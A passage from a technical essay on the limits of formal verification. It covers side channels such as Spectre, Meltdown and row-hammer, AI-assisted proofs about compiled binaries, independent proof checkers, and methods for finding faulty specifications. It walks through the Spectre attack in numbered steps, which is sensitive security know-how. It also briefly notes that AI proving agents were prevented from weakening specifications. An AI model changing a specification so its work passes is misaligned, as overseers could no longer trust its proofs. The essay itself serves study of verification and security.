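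Such a theorem still depends on what the machine model assumes each instruction reveals. In their model of RISC-V, an addition reveals nothing and a load reveals only its address. If a real processor reveals more, the code may leak despite the proof. For example, HACL* assumes that integer multiplication takes constant time. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala point out in *Granite* (2026) that this is false of some Arm and older Intel-type processors.

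### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks that broke a more basic assumption, that a program reveals only what it actually does. One form of the first attack, Spectre, uses code like this:

```
if (i < size) {
    y = A[i];
    z = B[y];
}
```

Checking i may take hundreds of cycles if `size` is not in the cache. To avoid waiting, the processor guesses the outcome and carries on, which is called *speculative execution*. An attacker can exploit the guess as follows:

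1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid values of i, so that the processor learns to expect them.
2. The attacker calls it with an i beyond the end of A, chosen so that A[i] is a secret somewhere else in memory.
3. The processor guesses that i is valid, reads the secret into y, and reads B[y], which brings that part of B into the cache.
4. The processor notices the mistake and undoes the changes to y and z, but not the change to the cache.
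5. The attacker measures which part of B is now fast to read, and learns something about y.

In the usual model, the trace for an invalid i contains only the failed check, so it is the same for every secret. A proof that the code is constant-time would therefore be valid, even though the code leaks on many real processors.

The second attack, Meltdown, let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. The page tables prohibited this, and affected processors did report an error, but only after passing the forbidden value to later instructions. Those instructions left a trace in the cache, as in Spectre. So even a kernel that set up its page tables exactly as specified could leak secrets on such a chip.

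Researchers responded by adding the processor's wrong guesses to the model. A program is *speculatively constant-time* if its trace is independent of secrets even when the processor guesses wrongly. In *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation*, Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025) proved that a small compiler, based on the one for the cryptographic language Jasmin, preserves this property. They also corrected Jasmin's checker for it and found that they could fix all existing cryptographic code in Jasmin with minimal impact. These results cover the kinds of speculation in the new model, but processors may have others.

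### Time protection

An operating system can also try to stop programs from detecting each other's effects on the hardware, whatever those programs do. In 2019 Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues built this into an experimental version of seL4 and called it *time protection*.

The kernel divides caches that are large enough by giving each domain pages of memory that map to different parts of the cache, so one domain cannot push out another's data. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel, because otherwise one domain could tell from the cache which kernel calls another had made. Smaller caches and branch predictors cannot be divided, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches domains. But clearing a cache takes longer if the last program wrote a lot of data to it, and the next domain could measure the delay. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it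 starts the next domain.

Time protection works only with hardware support. Ge and colleagues found that some processors had no way to reset all the relevant state, and programs on different cores still compete for the connection to memory. The published seL4 proofs do not cover time protection. Proving that it works requires a hardware guarantee about what can affect timing, which instruction-set manuals do not usually provide.

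### Contracts between hardware and software

A *leakage contract* is a promise about what each instruction may reveal. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives the example of a processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. This processor violates a contract that lets division reveal only the number being divided, because 0 ÷ 0 takes one cycle and 0 ÷ 42 takes 32, although the number being divided is the same. A contract that lets division reveal the divisor is correct but broader than necessary. The most precise contract lets division reveal only whether the divisor is 0 or 1.

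A processor satisfies a contract if any two runs that look the same according to the contract also look the same to the attacker, provided that the caches and other hidden parts of the processor start in the same state. This separates the work of hardware and software designers:

```
processor:   same contract trace  =>  same observations for the attacker
program:     same public data     =>  same contract trace
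together:    same public data     =>  same observations for the attacker
```

Programmers need to know only the contract, and hardware designers can change anything that does not violate it.

Researchers have proved that several small open-source RISC-V processors satisfy such contracts. The tool *VeloCT* (2025) scales to the much more complex BOOM processor, but it only identifies instructions that are safe to use with secrets. It excludes jumps and memory accesses, even on public data. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) describes a method that produces a contract for a given processor and proves it correct, but people still have to suggest the possible kinds of leak from which the method builds the contract.

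In *Granite* (July 2026), Lau and colleagues proved that the cycle-by-cycle timing of a processor with branch prediction and interrupts depends only on what its contract allows. They combined this proof with a verified checker for constant-time code and applied the result to an implementation of the Salsa20 cipher. The final theorem is about the program running on the processor design and does not mention the contract, so users need not trust the contract. A mistake in it would have made one of the two proofs fail or would not affect the final result.

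The proof also had to deal with the refinement paradox. The contract lets the processor choose when to handle an interrupt, so a bad design could leak a secret bit by handling the interrupt at once if the bit is 1 and later if it is 0. *Granite* therefore requires a fixed function of public information, like the function f above, that accounts for every such choice.

The processor has only a small instruction set and runs one thread at a time. Reineke writes that current methods do not scale to complex commercial processors, whose designs are usually secret. Arm and Intel now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. These guarantees do not rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution, and nobody has yet expressed them precisely as a leakage contract.

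For commercial chips, researchers rely on testing. A tool named *Revizor* generates random programs and pairs of inputs that a contract treats as indistinguishable, runs them on the chip, and looks for differences in the cache, each of which violates the contract. Researchers later used an improved version to find several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Like Csmith, Revizor can find violations but cannot prove that there are none.

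### Row-hammer and the list of channels

Row-hammer attacks originally changed data instead of revealing it, so they were not a side channel. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away and needs regular refreshing. Repeatedly accessing one row speeds up the leakage in its neighbours, and some bits flip before the next refresh. In 2015, researchers at Google used this to flip bits in page tables and take control of a computer. Because a bit's chance of flipping depends on the bits around it, a later attack, RAMBleed, was able to use row-hammer to read secrets.

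None of this appears in a processor's instruction manual, or even in a complete description of its logic circuits. People could add it to a model now that they know about it, but it is harder to show that nothing else is missing.

A proof can sometimes rule out unforeseen channels within a model. In November 2012 the seL4 team finished a proof of information flow that had taken 3.5 person-years. In their paper, they warned that programs might still communicate through a processor register that the kernel neither reads nor clears. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a channel. Arm processors keep a small record of which memory a program is about to update. seL4 did not clear this record when switching between programs, so one program could set it and another could detect it. The team then used a formal model of the Arm instruction set to prove what the kernel had to clear. That proof covers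 every piece of state in the model, including any that nobody had thought of as a channel.

*Granite* achieves something similar for timing. Its theorem covers the timing of the whole design and doesn't depend on a list of caches and predictors, so it rules out both known and unknown causes of timing leaks, as long as the chip matches the design.

Someone still has to list what the attacker can observe. *Granite* covers the signals in each clock cycle, but not timing within a cycle, power use or physical access to the chip. Other researchers have proved a contract for power use on Ibex, a small RISC-V processor, after specifying how its power use depends on its state. *Provably secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte, 2018) gives an open-ended list of side channels that includes light, heat, sound, power and time.

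No proof about software can establish that attackers can measure only what its model includes, because that depends on physics and the attackers' equipment. How much this matters depends on their access. Attackers who can reach a server only over a network can mostly measure response times and the size and order of messages. Someone who has stolen a payment card can also measure its power use and radio emissions, heat it, or shine a laser at the chip.

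## How much of the gap closes when proofs reach machine code?

Several of the faults in CompCert and in constant-time code arose in the translation from source code to machine code. The seL4 team checked that translation for one kernel. Researchers can also leave out the source code and prove a property directly of the *binary*, the file that the processor runs. Until recently, this took too much work for most software. In October and November 2026, three teams that relied heavily on AI systems published such proofs, one of them for 123 libraries.

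### What a binary proof no longer has to trust

The function `store(i, d)` from the CompCert example, which writes d into element i of the array `digits`, shows the difference. On a 64-bit RISC-V processor a compiler might turn it into this:

```
lla  a2, digits     put the address of digits in register a2
slli a0, a0, 2      multiply i by 4, the size of an element in bytes
add  a2, a2, a0     add the two
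sw   a1, 0(a2)      store d at the resulting address
ret                 return to the caller
```

In C, `store(4, 1)` has no defined meaning, but in machine code it writes 1 to the address 16 bytes after the start of `digits`. If the variable `unlocked` is stored there, the lock opens, and a proof about the binary has to account for this. Integers also have a fixed size in machine code, so the wraparound in the factorial program would be visible.

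A binary proof needs no formal description of C. Nobody has to trust the compiler, preprocessor, assembler or linker either, because any mistakes they made are already in the instructions being verified. The same is true of the C library if the program is *statically linked*, meaning that the linker has copied the library's code into the file. As Keles points out, one model of the machine is enough for programs in every language.

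The proof still relies on a model of what each instruction does to registers and memory, and a model of the operating system. It needs the second because ordinary programs request memory and file data from the operating system, and the proof must cover every possible response. If memory requests always succeed in the model, as they do in CompCert's, a program that crashes when one fails can still be proved correct. Keles thinks binary proofs solve only a small part of the problem, since both models need separate checking. But many projects can share the models, so they need checking only once for each kind of machine.

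A model can also include hardware faults. Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026) built LAPSE, a framework for proving that binaries remain correct when user-specified hardware faults occur during a run. The proof then covers part of what was an assumption about the environment, although someone still has to choose a realistic list of faults.

### The light-bulb controller

In 2021 Andres Erbsen and colleagues extended verification below machine code for a very small system, a controller that receives network packets and switches a light bulb on or off. They proved the application, its device drivers, the compiler and the design of a RISC-V processor correct in Coq, and combined the results into a single theorem.

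The theorem is about the signals that pass between the processor and its devices, and the RISC-V model appears only in the proof. The software proofs use the model, and the processor proof shows that the design carries out instructions as the model describes. Users therefore do not have to trust the model, just as they do not have to trust the leakage contract in *Granite*. They still have to trust the network hardware and the tools that turn the processor design into circuits.

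The specification was short, but it required only that the record of inputs and outputs up to any moment be the beginning of a permitted record. A controller that never did anything would satisfy this, so the proof does not guarantee that the light comes on, which can only be checked by running the device.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

The 2026 projects stop at the instruction set but cover much larger programs. The largest of them started from *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source libraries. Each library needs a *harness*, a small program that passes the generated bytes to it. For an imaginary library that decodes images, the harness might be:

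```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    image *img = decode(data, size);
    if (img) free_image(img);
    return 0;
}
```

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the results of a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper that examines the method, describes how a harness became a specification:

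1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into one statically linked RISC-V binary.
2. A tool combines this binary with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and with the property that the program never crashes.
3. The result is a specification that amounts to "the fuzz test always passes". Nobody writes any part of it by hand.

With the limit on input size, the theorem has this form:

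```
for every input shorter than 64 MB:
    every run of the binary in the model exits normally
```

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 harnesses. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, well short of the billion that Keles reported. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian summary of the work, reports that a binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction.

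A program that can crash can't be validly proved crash-free, so failed proof attempts are a way to find bugs. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and prepared fixes for them. These fixes may be the most useful result for people who run the libraries today, because a fix to the source code helps on every kind of processor.

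In two further experiments, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how Python programs behave. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both this interpreter and the standard one, CPython. The results agreed for 99.95 percent of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. The machine models need a similar comparison with real processors and Linux.

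### What "no crash" leaves out

EconoTimes describes the proved property as a normal exit without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Memory errors need to be listed separately from crashes because a processor does not fault on `store(4, 1)` if the program is allowed to write to both variables. Assertions let a harness check for more than crashes and memory errors. For example, the harness of a compression library can compress its input, decompress the result and assert that the two are equal. The theorem then covers that equality for every permitted input.

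Without assertions, the specification is very weak. A version of `decode` that returned no image for any input would pass the harness above, and so would one that returned the wrong image. The property also doesn't cover whether a program leaks secrets.

A harness usually exercises the library in a single way. Suppose the image library also has a `resize` function that writes past the end of its buffer. The harness never calls it, so the theorem about `decode` is true but the library is still dangerous. *Pre-QED* shows that such proofs can hold while the library remains buggy. It proposes *verification harnesses*, which model every legal way of using a library, and provides them for 29 libraries. Proving these is harder, and for now they are a public challenge. Someone must also decide which uses are legal, which brings back some of the work that the automatic method avoided. For instance,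 calling `free_image` twice on the same image is normally the caller's mistake.

According to OpenNET, the formal models leave out several threads running at once, dynamic linking, and abnormal behaviour of real hardware. With dynamic linking, the system loads shared libraries when the program starts, so their code is not in the program's own file. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them dynamically with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The verified binaries are for RISC-V and use a simpler C library, musl.

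The theorem covers one RISC-V binary, but the library on an ordinary laptop is a different binary, so for most users the compiler is back in the trusted computing base. To apply the result to their copy, they have to assume that another compiler translated the same source correctly and that the source behaves the same on x86. The second assumption can fail even if the compiler has no bugs, because undefined behaviour may be harmless in one memory layout and dangerous in another. The RISC-V proof is still good evidence about the x86 library, since most bugs in the source would appear in both binaries.

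### A proof for x86

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 started work on verifying x86 binaries in mid-September 2026. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what they believe is the first published machine-checked proof covering a whole run of a statically linked x86 program that uses glibc. The proof covers everything from when Linux loads the program, through memory allocation, input and output, to when the program exits.

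Most of the extra difficulty comes from code that runs before the program's own code. On x86, glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching `main`, where a C program starts, as musl does on RISC-V. glibc also picks different versions of common functions for different processors. For `strcmp`, which compares two strings, the version it picked for the team's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, whereas musl's version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

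The team's model, written in Lean, covers single-threaded programs under 64-bit Linux. The theorem guarantees that every run reaching `main` ends in a specified way. It also allows a run to crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, but restricts what the program can output in that case. A binary that always crashed before `main` would therefore satisfy much of the specification. One successful test run rules out that case, but not an occasional start-up crash.

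The proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's virtual machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. It therefore covers a realistic environment, but only one instance of it. Leip presents it as a research preview, and its main value is the reusable model and proof tools.

### A proof of what Signal's users want

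The properties proved in AlphaProof Code, Google DeepMind's project on the Signal messenger, are much closer to what people want from the software. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that Signal's compiled code provides authentication, *forward secrecy* and *post-compromise security*, among other things. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

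The binary is for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it is a small command-line program linked with Signal's library, and it covers session setup and messaging between two people. The main proofs concern attackers without quantum computers and assume the underlying cryptographic operations are secure. A separate proof in a symbolic model covers the secrecy of the first handshake against a future quantum attacker.

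The proofs exclude key generation. If a faulty generator produced only a million different keys, an attacker could try them all, and every theorem about what happens after key generation would still be true.

The AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model that people have to trust. That is still a lot to read carefully, and far more than the 7,000 lines of definitions behind the "UNKNOWN" discrepancy in the ARMv7 model. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents worked on the proofs by themselves. A proof counted only if Lean accepted it for the approved specification, so the proving agents could not make their task easier by changing the specification.

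To test whether the specification could detect real faults, the team also put two historical bugs back into test binaries and obtained machine-checked proofs that each binary violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This rules out a specification so weak that it would accept anything. It is weaker evidence that the specification would detect unfamiliar bugs, because the team tested only two and knew about both. The work took four weeks in total.

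### A buffer overflow beneath a verified program

Proofs about source code still depend on everything that runs beneath it. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of zlib in Lean, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is:

```
for all data under 1 GB:   decompress(compress(data)) = data
```

Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this, so the project also needs its other proofs, which cover the compression format.

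The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using a Claude agent to look for faults in a verified program. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not give up early on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of some 105.8 million executions. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two faults elsewhere.

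The first bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. A ZIP file has a field that gives the size of its compressed contents, and the reader requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with this field set to several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop.

The second was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that manages memory for every running Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime allocates n bytes plus 24 for a header. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum does not fit:

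```
24 + (2^64 - 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23
```

The runtime therefore allocated 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and then tried to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from the file into that space, so data from the file could overwrite whatever came next in memory. Another 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this through the same unchecked size field. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

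The theorems about lean-zip remain true, because in Lean's logic an array is a mathematical object and creating one involves no addition that could wrap around. A proof about the compiled binary would also cover the runtime's instructions. If its harness passed files to the archive reader, the 156-byte file would be one of the permitted inputs, and nobody could prove the program crash-free until the fault was fixed. Binary proofs are longer largely because they have to cover code like the runtime's.

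### Several checkers for one proof

A bug in Lean's proof checker would be worse than one in its runtime, because it could undermine any theorem. The Ethereum Foundation, which uses Lean for proofs about RISC-V, counts the runtime as part of what must be trusted only when someone runs a Lean program whose result matters, not when Lean checks a theorem about other code.

The Coq proof checker has had about one critical bug a year. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) is therefore too optimistic as a general description. It argues that it hardly matters if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker is a small, verified program and getting an invalid proof past it is virtually impossible. Users can reduce the risk by exporting the proof to a file and running a second checker that different people wrote, perhaps in a different language. A false theorem then gets through only if the same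 proof exploits a bug in each checker.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on November 20, 2026, is a large-scale example of this. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists that day's check results. Lean's own checker accepted all 175,187 modules. Among the independent checkers, Nanoda, which is written in Rust, accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes. Lean4lean also accepted every module, though five needed a higher step limit. Older versions of two checkers returned no result because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof.

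The independent checkers share some points of failure. They all apply the same rules of logic, so a contradiction in those rules would affect all of them. Con-leche and lean4lean also depend on Lean's compiler and runtime because they are built with Lean, while nanoda avoids this by using Rust.

None of these checkers can verify that a proof establishes the intended statement. If an author has quietly changed a definition, a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" may not be the Riemann hypothesis. Comparator, the validation tool that Keles mentions, addresses this. Someone first writes a short *challenge* file that contains the statements without proofs and uses only definitions from an agreed library. Comparator then checks that the finished proof establishes exactly those statements and uses only permitted axioms. Anthropic used it on Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem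 to confirm that the statement was the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

Comparator works especially well in mathematics because the challenge relies on definitions that many people already use and have read. For a program, the challenge has to contain the specification and the machine model, which may be new. Comparator can guarantee that nobody changed them after approval, but not that they are correct.

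The table shows which of the four links between a theorem and a deployed system each project strengthens.

| Project | Specification implies the intended property | Machine model matches the machine | Assumptions hold in use | Checker is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-bulb controller | Partly: covers all inputs and outputs, but allows doing nothing | Yes, down to the processor design | No | No |
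| Anthropic and Theorem | Slightly: no crash, usually in one pattern of use | Yes: no need to model C or trust the compiler | Partly: covers the C library, but most users run other binaries | No |
| Zellic and V12 | Slightly: a specified ending for runs that reach `main` | Yes, on a common type of processor | Partly: covers glibc's start-up, but on one processor | No |
| AlphaProof Code | Yes: security of sessions and messages | Yes, for Arm code | No: assumes good keys and secure basic operations | No |
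| lean-zip | Yes, for compression only | No: trusts Lean's compiler and runtime | No | No |
| Independent checkers and comparator | No, but they prevent later changes to the statement | No | No | Yes |

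## How can a specification be checked against what people want?

A specification may be wrong even if nobody has changed it since people approved it. No proof can rule this out, because what people want is not a formal statement. Researchers have developed several ways to look for mistakes in specifications, and a recent audit suggests that there are many.

### Eighty faulty specifications out of 161

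CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming problems for testing whether AI systems can write verified code. Each problem has an English description and a hand-written *reference specification* in Lean. The AI system writes its own specification from the description and tries to prove it equivalent to the reference. It also writes a program and tries to prove that the program satisfies the reference.

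In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on every CLEVER problem. When a system could not prove the two specifications equivalent, it had to say whether one of them was wrong and give an argument or a counterexample. The researchers concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were faulty. They sent all their findings to the CLEVER team, which accepted every one.

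Problem 49 asks for the remainder of 2ⁿ divided by p. In simplified notation, the reference was:

```
reference:   p > 0  and  result = 2^n mod p
intended:    if p > 0  then  result = 2^n mod p
```

The author wanted to exclude p = 0, but "and" makes p > 0 part of what the program has to achieve. No result satisfies the condition when p = 0, so no program can be proved correct. Sosso and colleagues found mix-ups between "and" and "if" in 15 problems.

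Problem 47 asks for the median of a list. If the number of items is even, the median is the average of the two middle ones. The reference divides the list into lower and upper numbers and then takes the wrong one from each part:

```
reference:   result = (smallest lower number + largest upper number) / 2
intended:    result = (largest lower number + smallest upper number) / 2
```

For the list 1, 2, 3, 10, the median is 2.5, but the reference's formula gives 5.5.

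In 48 of the 80 specifications, the fault came from a Lean pitfall. Besides the mix-ups with "and", these pitfalls included missing parentheses (12 problems) and subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. Most of the other specifications misstated the problem. Some faults made a specification impossible to satisfy, and others made it far too weak. For example, a program that always answers "YES" satisfies the reference specification for problem 110.

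Proving programs correct exposed about half of the faults. Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 flawed problems (the 80, plus one with a fault in a helper function). It succeeded for 13 of the 17 whose fault weakened the specification, but for only 21 of the other 64. Requiring a finished proof is therefore a good way to find specifications that are too strong, but it seldom reveals weak ones.

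The error rate is probably lower for specifications that people have already used in a proof. CLEVER came with Lean programs for only 43 of its problems and complete correctness proofs for only four, so nobody had tested most of its reference specifications this way. An attempt to prove that any program meets the specification for problem 49 would have failed at p = 0. The error in Cryspen's ML-KEM specification also went unnoticed because nobody had used that specification in a proof.

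### Errors and alternative readings

For another 13 problems, the reference was sound but the AI systems' specifications followed a different reading of the English. In Problem 30, for example, the task is to return the positive numbers in a list. The reference accepts them in any order, while the AI systems' specifications required the original order. Both readings are reasonable, and only the person who wants the program can choose between them.

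Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for all defensible readings of the problems where its specification had not yet matched the reference. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference. Many of these references were faulty, but the extra readings added only four matches even on problems with sound references.

An error is sometimes hard to tell from an alternative reading. Problem 27 is to swap upper and lower case in a text. The reference requires each output letter to have the opposite case of the input letter but doesn't require it to be the same letter, so "Ab" may become "xY". The audit lists this as an error, although the paper elsewhere calls it an uncommon but defensible reading. Few people who asked for this program would be happy with "xY". The AI systems' answers also differed most on such cases, and all three systems recognised an alternative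 reading in only eight of the 13 problems.

### Changing the program

*Mutation testing* began as a way to find out whether a set of tests is any good. Applied to specifications, it works like this:

1. Start with a program that satisfies its specification.
2. Make one small change, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a line. The result is called a *mutant*.
3. Run the verifier on the mutant, with the specification unchanged.
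4. If the mutant fails, the specification rules out that change. If it passes, find out whether it behaves differently from the original, and whether anybody would mind.

Ji and Xu, in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, give the example of a routine that adds 1 to every number in a list v. Its specification is:

```
for every position i in the result:   result[i] = v[i] + 1
```

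The mutant deletes the last item before returning the list, so it turns 3, 5, 8 into 4, 6 instead of 4, 6, 9. The mutant still passes because the condition covers only positions that exist in the result. The specification also needs to require the result to be as long as v.

In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied this method to 794 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier. Their tool makes 40 kinds of change to a program and produced 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification ruled out 82 percent of its mutants, but 30,459 mutants passed in total.

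A mutant that passes may indicate a weak specification, but it doesn't prove that the specification is weak. The researchers inspected 284 passing mutants from 24 files, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, 77 pointed to a weakness, and 50 were unclear. The 77 came from just five specifications. One of these, for a routine that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but not to contain the new value, so a routine that returned the old tree unchanged would pass.

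Ji and Xu's tool, FAST, uses the program's existing tests to sort the mutants. If a mutant passes the verifier but fails a test, the specification leaves out behaviour that somebody evidently cared about. If it passes both, the gap may be deliberate, or the tests may have the same gap. To find less obvious weaknesses, FAST also keeps the mutants that cause the fewest verification errors and changes them further. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2024) also reports that FAST helped to confirm 13 blind spots in the Diem Payment Network and 21 in S2N, Amazon's implementation of TLS. Dedicated experts in formal methods had written both specifications.

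Mutation testing cannot find a mistake that the original program shares with its specification. It also easily misses gaps that only several coordinated edits would reveal. The seven-line patch that disabled IronFleet's duplicate detection was in effect a mutant, but people designed it by hand.

### Changing the specification

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead leaves the program and its proof unchanged and makes the specification slightly stronger. If the proof still succeeds, the program does more than the original specification requires, and the developer can decide whether the extra behaviour was intended. Specifications are usually shorter than programs, so there are fewer changes to try. A tool can also discard many useless changes automatically, because any weaker version of the specification is bound to pass.

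Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, including a file server, a solver for logical formulas and the AWS Encryption SDK. They used mutation, automatic checks for outputs that a specification hardly restricts, and small proofs about the specification itself. Amaral and colleagues credit mutation with finding two of the bugs.

### Does the specification determine the output?

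Silva and colleagues ask a question with a precise answer: does the specification allow exactly one output for every permitted input? Let P be the precondition and Q the postcondition. For each input x that satisfies P, let A(x) be the set of outputs y for which Q(x, y) is true. They then define four cases:

```
strong:       A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted x
weak:         A(x) has more than one member for some permitted x
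infeasible:   A(x) is empty for some permitted x
vacuous:      there is no permitted x
```

The reference for 2ⁿ mod p is infeasible because A is empty when p = 0. Here "weak" has a broader meaning than usual and covers any specification that allows more than one output for some input, even if all those outputs are acceptable.

The main step in showing that a specification is strong is to prove this:

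```
for every permitted x, and all y1 and y2:
    if Q(x, y1) and Q(x, y2), then y1 = y2
```

An earlier project, VeriEquivBench, introduced a check of this kind. It takes an arbitrary output that satisfies the specification, calls the program on the same input, and asks the verifier to prove the two outputs equal. A proof shows that the specification is strong, but a failure shows very little because the verifier may have missed a proof. Silva and colleagues' tool, DafnyCert, calls the program twice instead. The verifier can use only the fact that both results satisfy the specification, so it can prove them equal only if the specification forces them to be. This check recognised 515 of 587 strong specifications, compared with 453 for the earlier one.

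DafnyCert can also show that a specification is weak by finding a second program that satisfies it but gives a different output from the original program on some input. It generates candidates by mutation and runs them on random inputs to filter out mutants that behave like the original.

One of its examples is a routine that works out how many rungs somebody must add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. The specification required only this:

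```
result >= 0
```

VeriEquivBench had labelled this specification strong, but DafnyCert replaced the whole routine with one that always returns 0, and the replacement passed the verifier. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462, not 0.

Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 specifications and found that 3,323 were weak. That proportion isn't very informative, because one of the datasets, VeriEquivBench, includes specifications that a language model was asked to make weak. The labelling errors are more informative. In VeriEquivBench files with a single routine, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. People labelled another dataset, Dafny-Synthesis, much more accurately, but 19 of the 185 specifications they called strong were weak.

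Many correct specifications are weak in this sense on purpose. A route planner may return either of two equally short routes. seL4's abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready, and a numerical equation solver may return any answer within a small tolerance. Fixing all these choices would make the specification longer and prevent programmers from later switching to a faster method that chose differently. A search for weak specifications will therefore flag many that need no repair.

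A strong specification can also be wrong. The CLEVER reference specification for a simple cipher shifted letters in the wrong direction, so it described decryption instead of encryption. Such a specification can allow only one output for each message, with that output being wrong every time. In Dafny-Synthesis, Silva and colleagues found one specification that allowed only one output but did not match the English description.

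### Known outputs and expected consequences

Developers can also test a specification before anyone has written the program. In the method Lahiri describes, they take an input with a known correct output and check that the specification accepts the pair. They then alter the output and check that the specification rejects the new pair.

Suppose somebody asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Lahiri proposes this postcondition for the second reading:

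```
every item in the result occurs exactly once in the input
every item that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result
```

The specification accepts the output 1, 3, 4. It rejects 1, 2, 3, 4 because the input contains 2 twice, and it rejects 1, 3 because 4 is missing. But it also accepts 1, 1, 3, 4, which contains a duplicate. The test would reveal this only if one of the altered outputs repeated an item. The choice of input also matters, because CLEVER's wrong formula for the median gives the correct answer, 2.5, for the list 1, 2, 3, 4.

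A proof can cover more cases than a test. The developer writes down a property that should follow from the specification and tries to prove it. For the weak sorting specification, which requires only ascending order, the developer might try to prove that the output for 1, 6, 7, 2 can't be the empty list. The proof fails because an empty list counts as being in ascending order. The developer can then confirm the bug by proving that the specification allows the empty list. Goldweber and colleagues point out that a proof may also fail because the developer hasn't given the verifier enough guidance, so a failed proof alone doesn't show that the specification is wrong.

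One consequence worth proving for almost any specification is that some program can satisfy it. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 43 larger programming tasks with 2,705 specifications. An AI system that cannot solve a task may instead submit a proof that no program satisfies a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs exposed several errors that people had missed while preparing the tasks. Such a check would catch the mistake about 2ⁿ mod p, but not the reversed cipher, since a program that decrypts can satisfy that specification. More generally, proving consequences of a specification reveals only the omissions that somebody thought to check for. IronFleet's developers, for example, could have proved many facts about their specification without considering duplicate requests.

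### Second specifications and human readers

Another method is to have someone else write a second specification and compare the two. This tends to expose slips such as a missing pair of parentheses, because a second author is unlikely to make the same one. The CLEVER audit is a large test of this method, and it worked well there. According to Sosso and colleagues, earlier automatic testing had flagged only 18 of CLEVER's references.

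It fails if both authors make the same mistake. Problem 97 involves the last digits of two numbers, and the reference went wrong for negative ones. In Lean, −13 mod 10 is 7, although the last digit of −13 is 3. GPT-5.4 made the same mistake in its own specification, so it was able to prove the two equivalent. (A test with −15 would not have helped, because the answer is 5 either way.)

A proof of equivalence can also be vacuous. CLEVER asked for a proof of this statement:

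```
for every program f:
    f satisfies specification 1 on all inputs
    if and only if f satisfies specification 2 on all inputs
```

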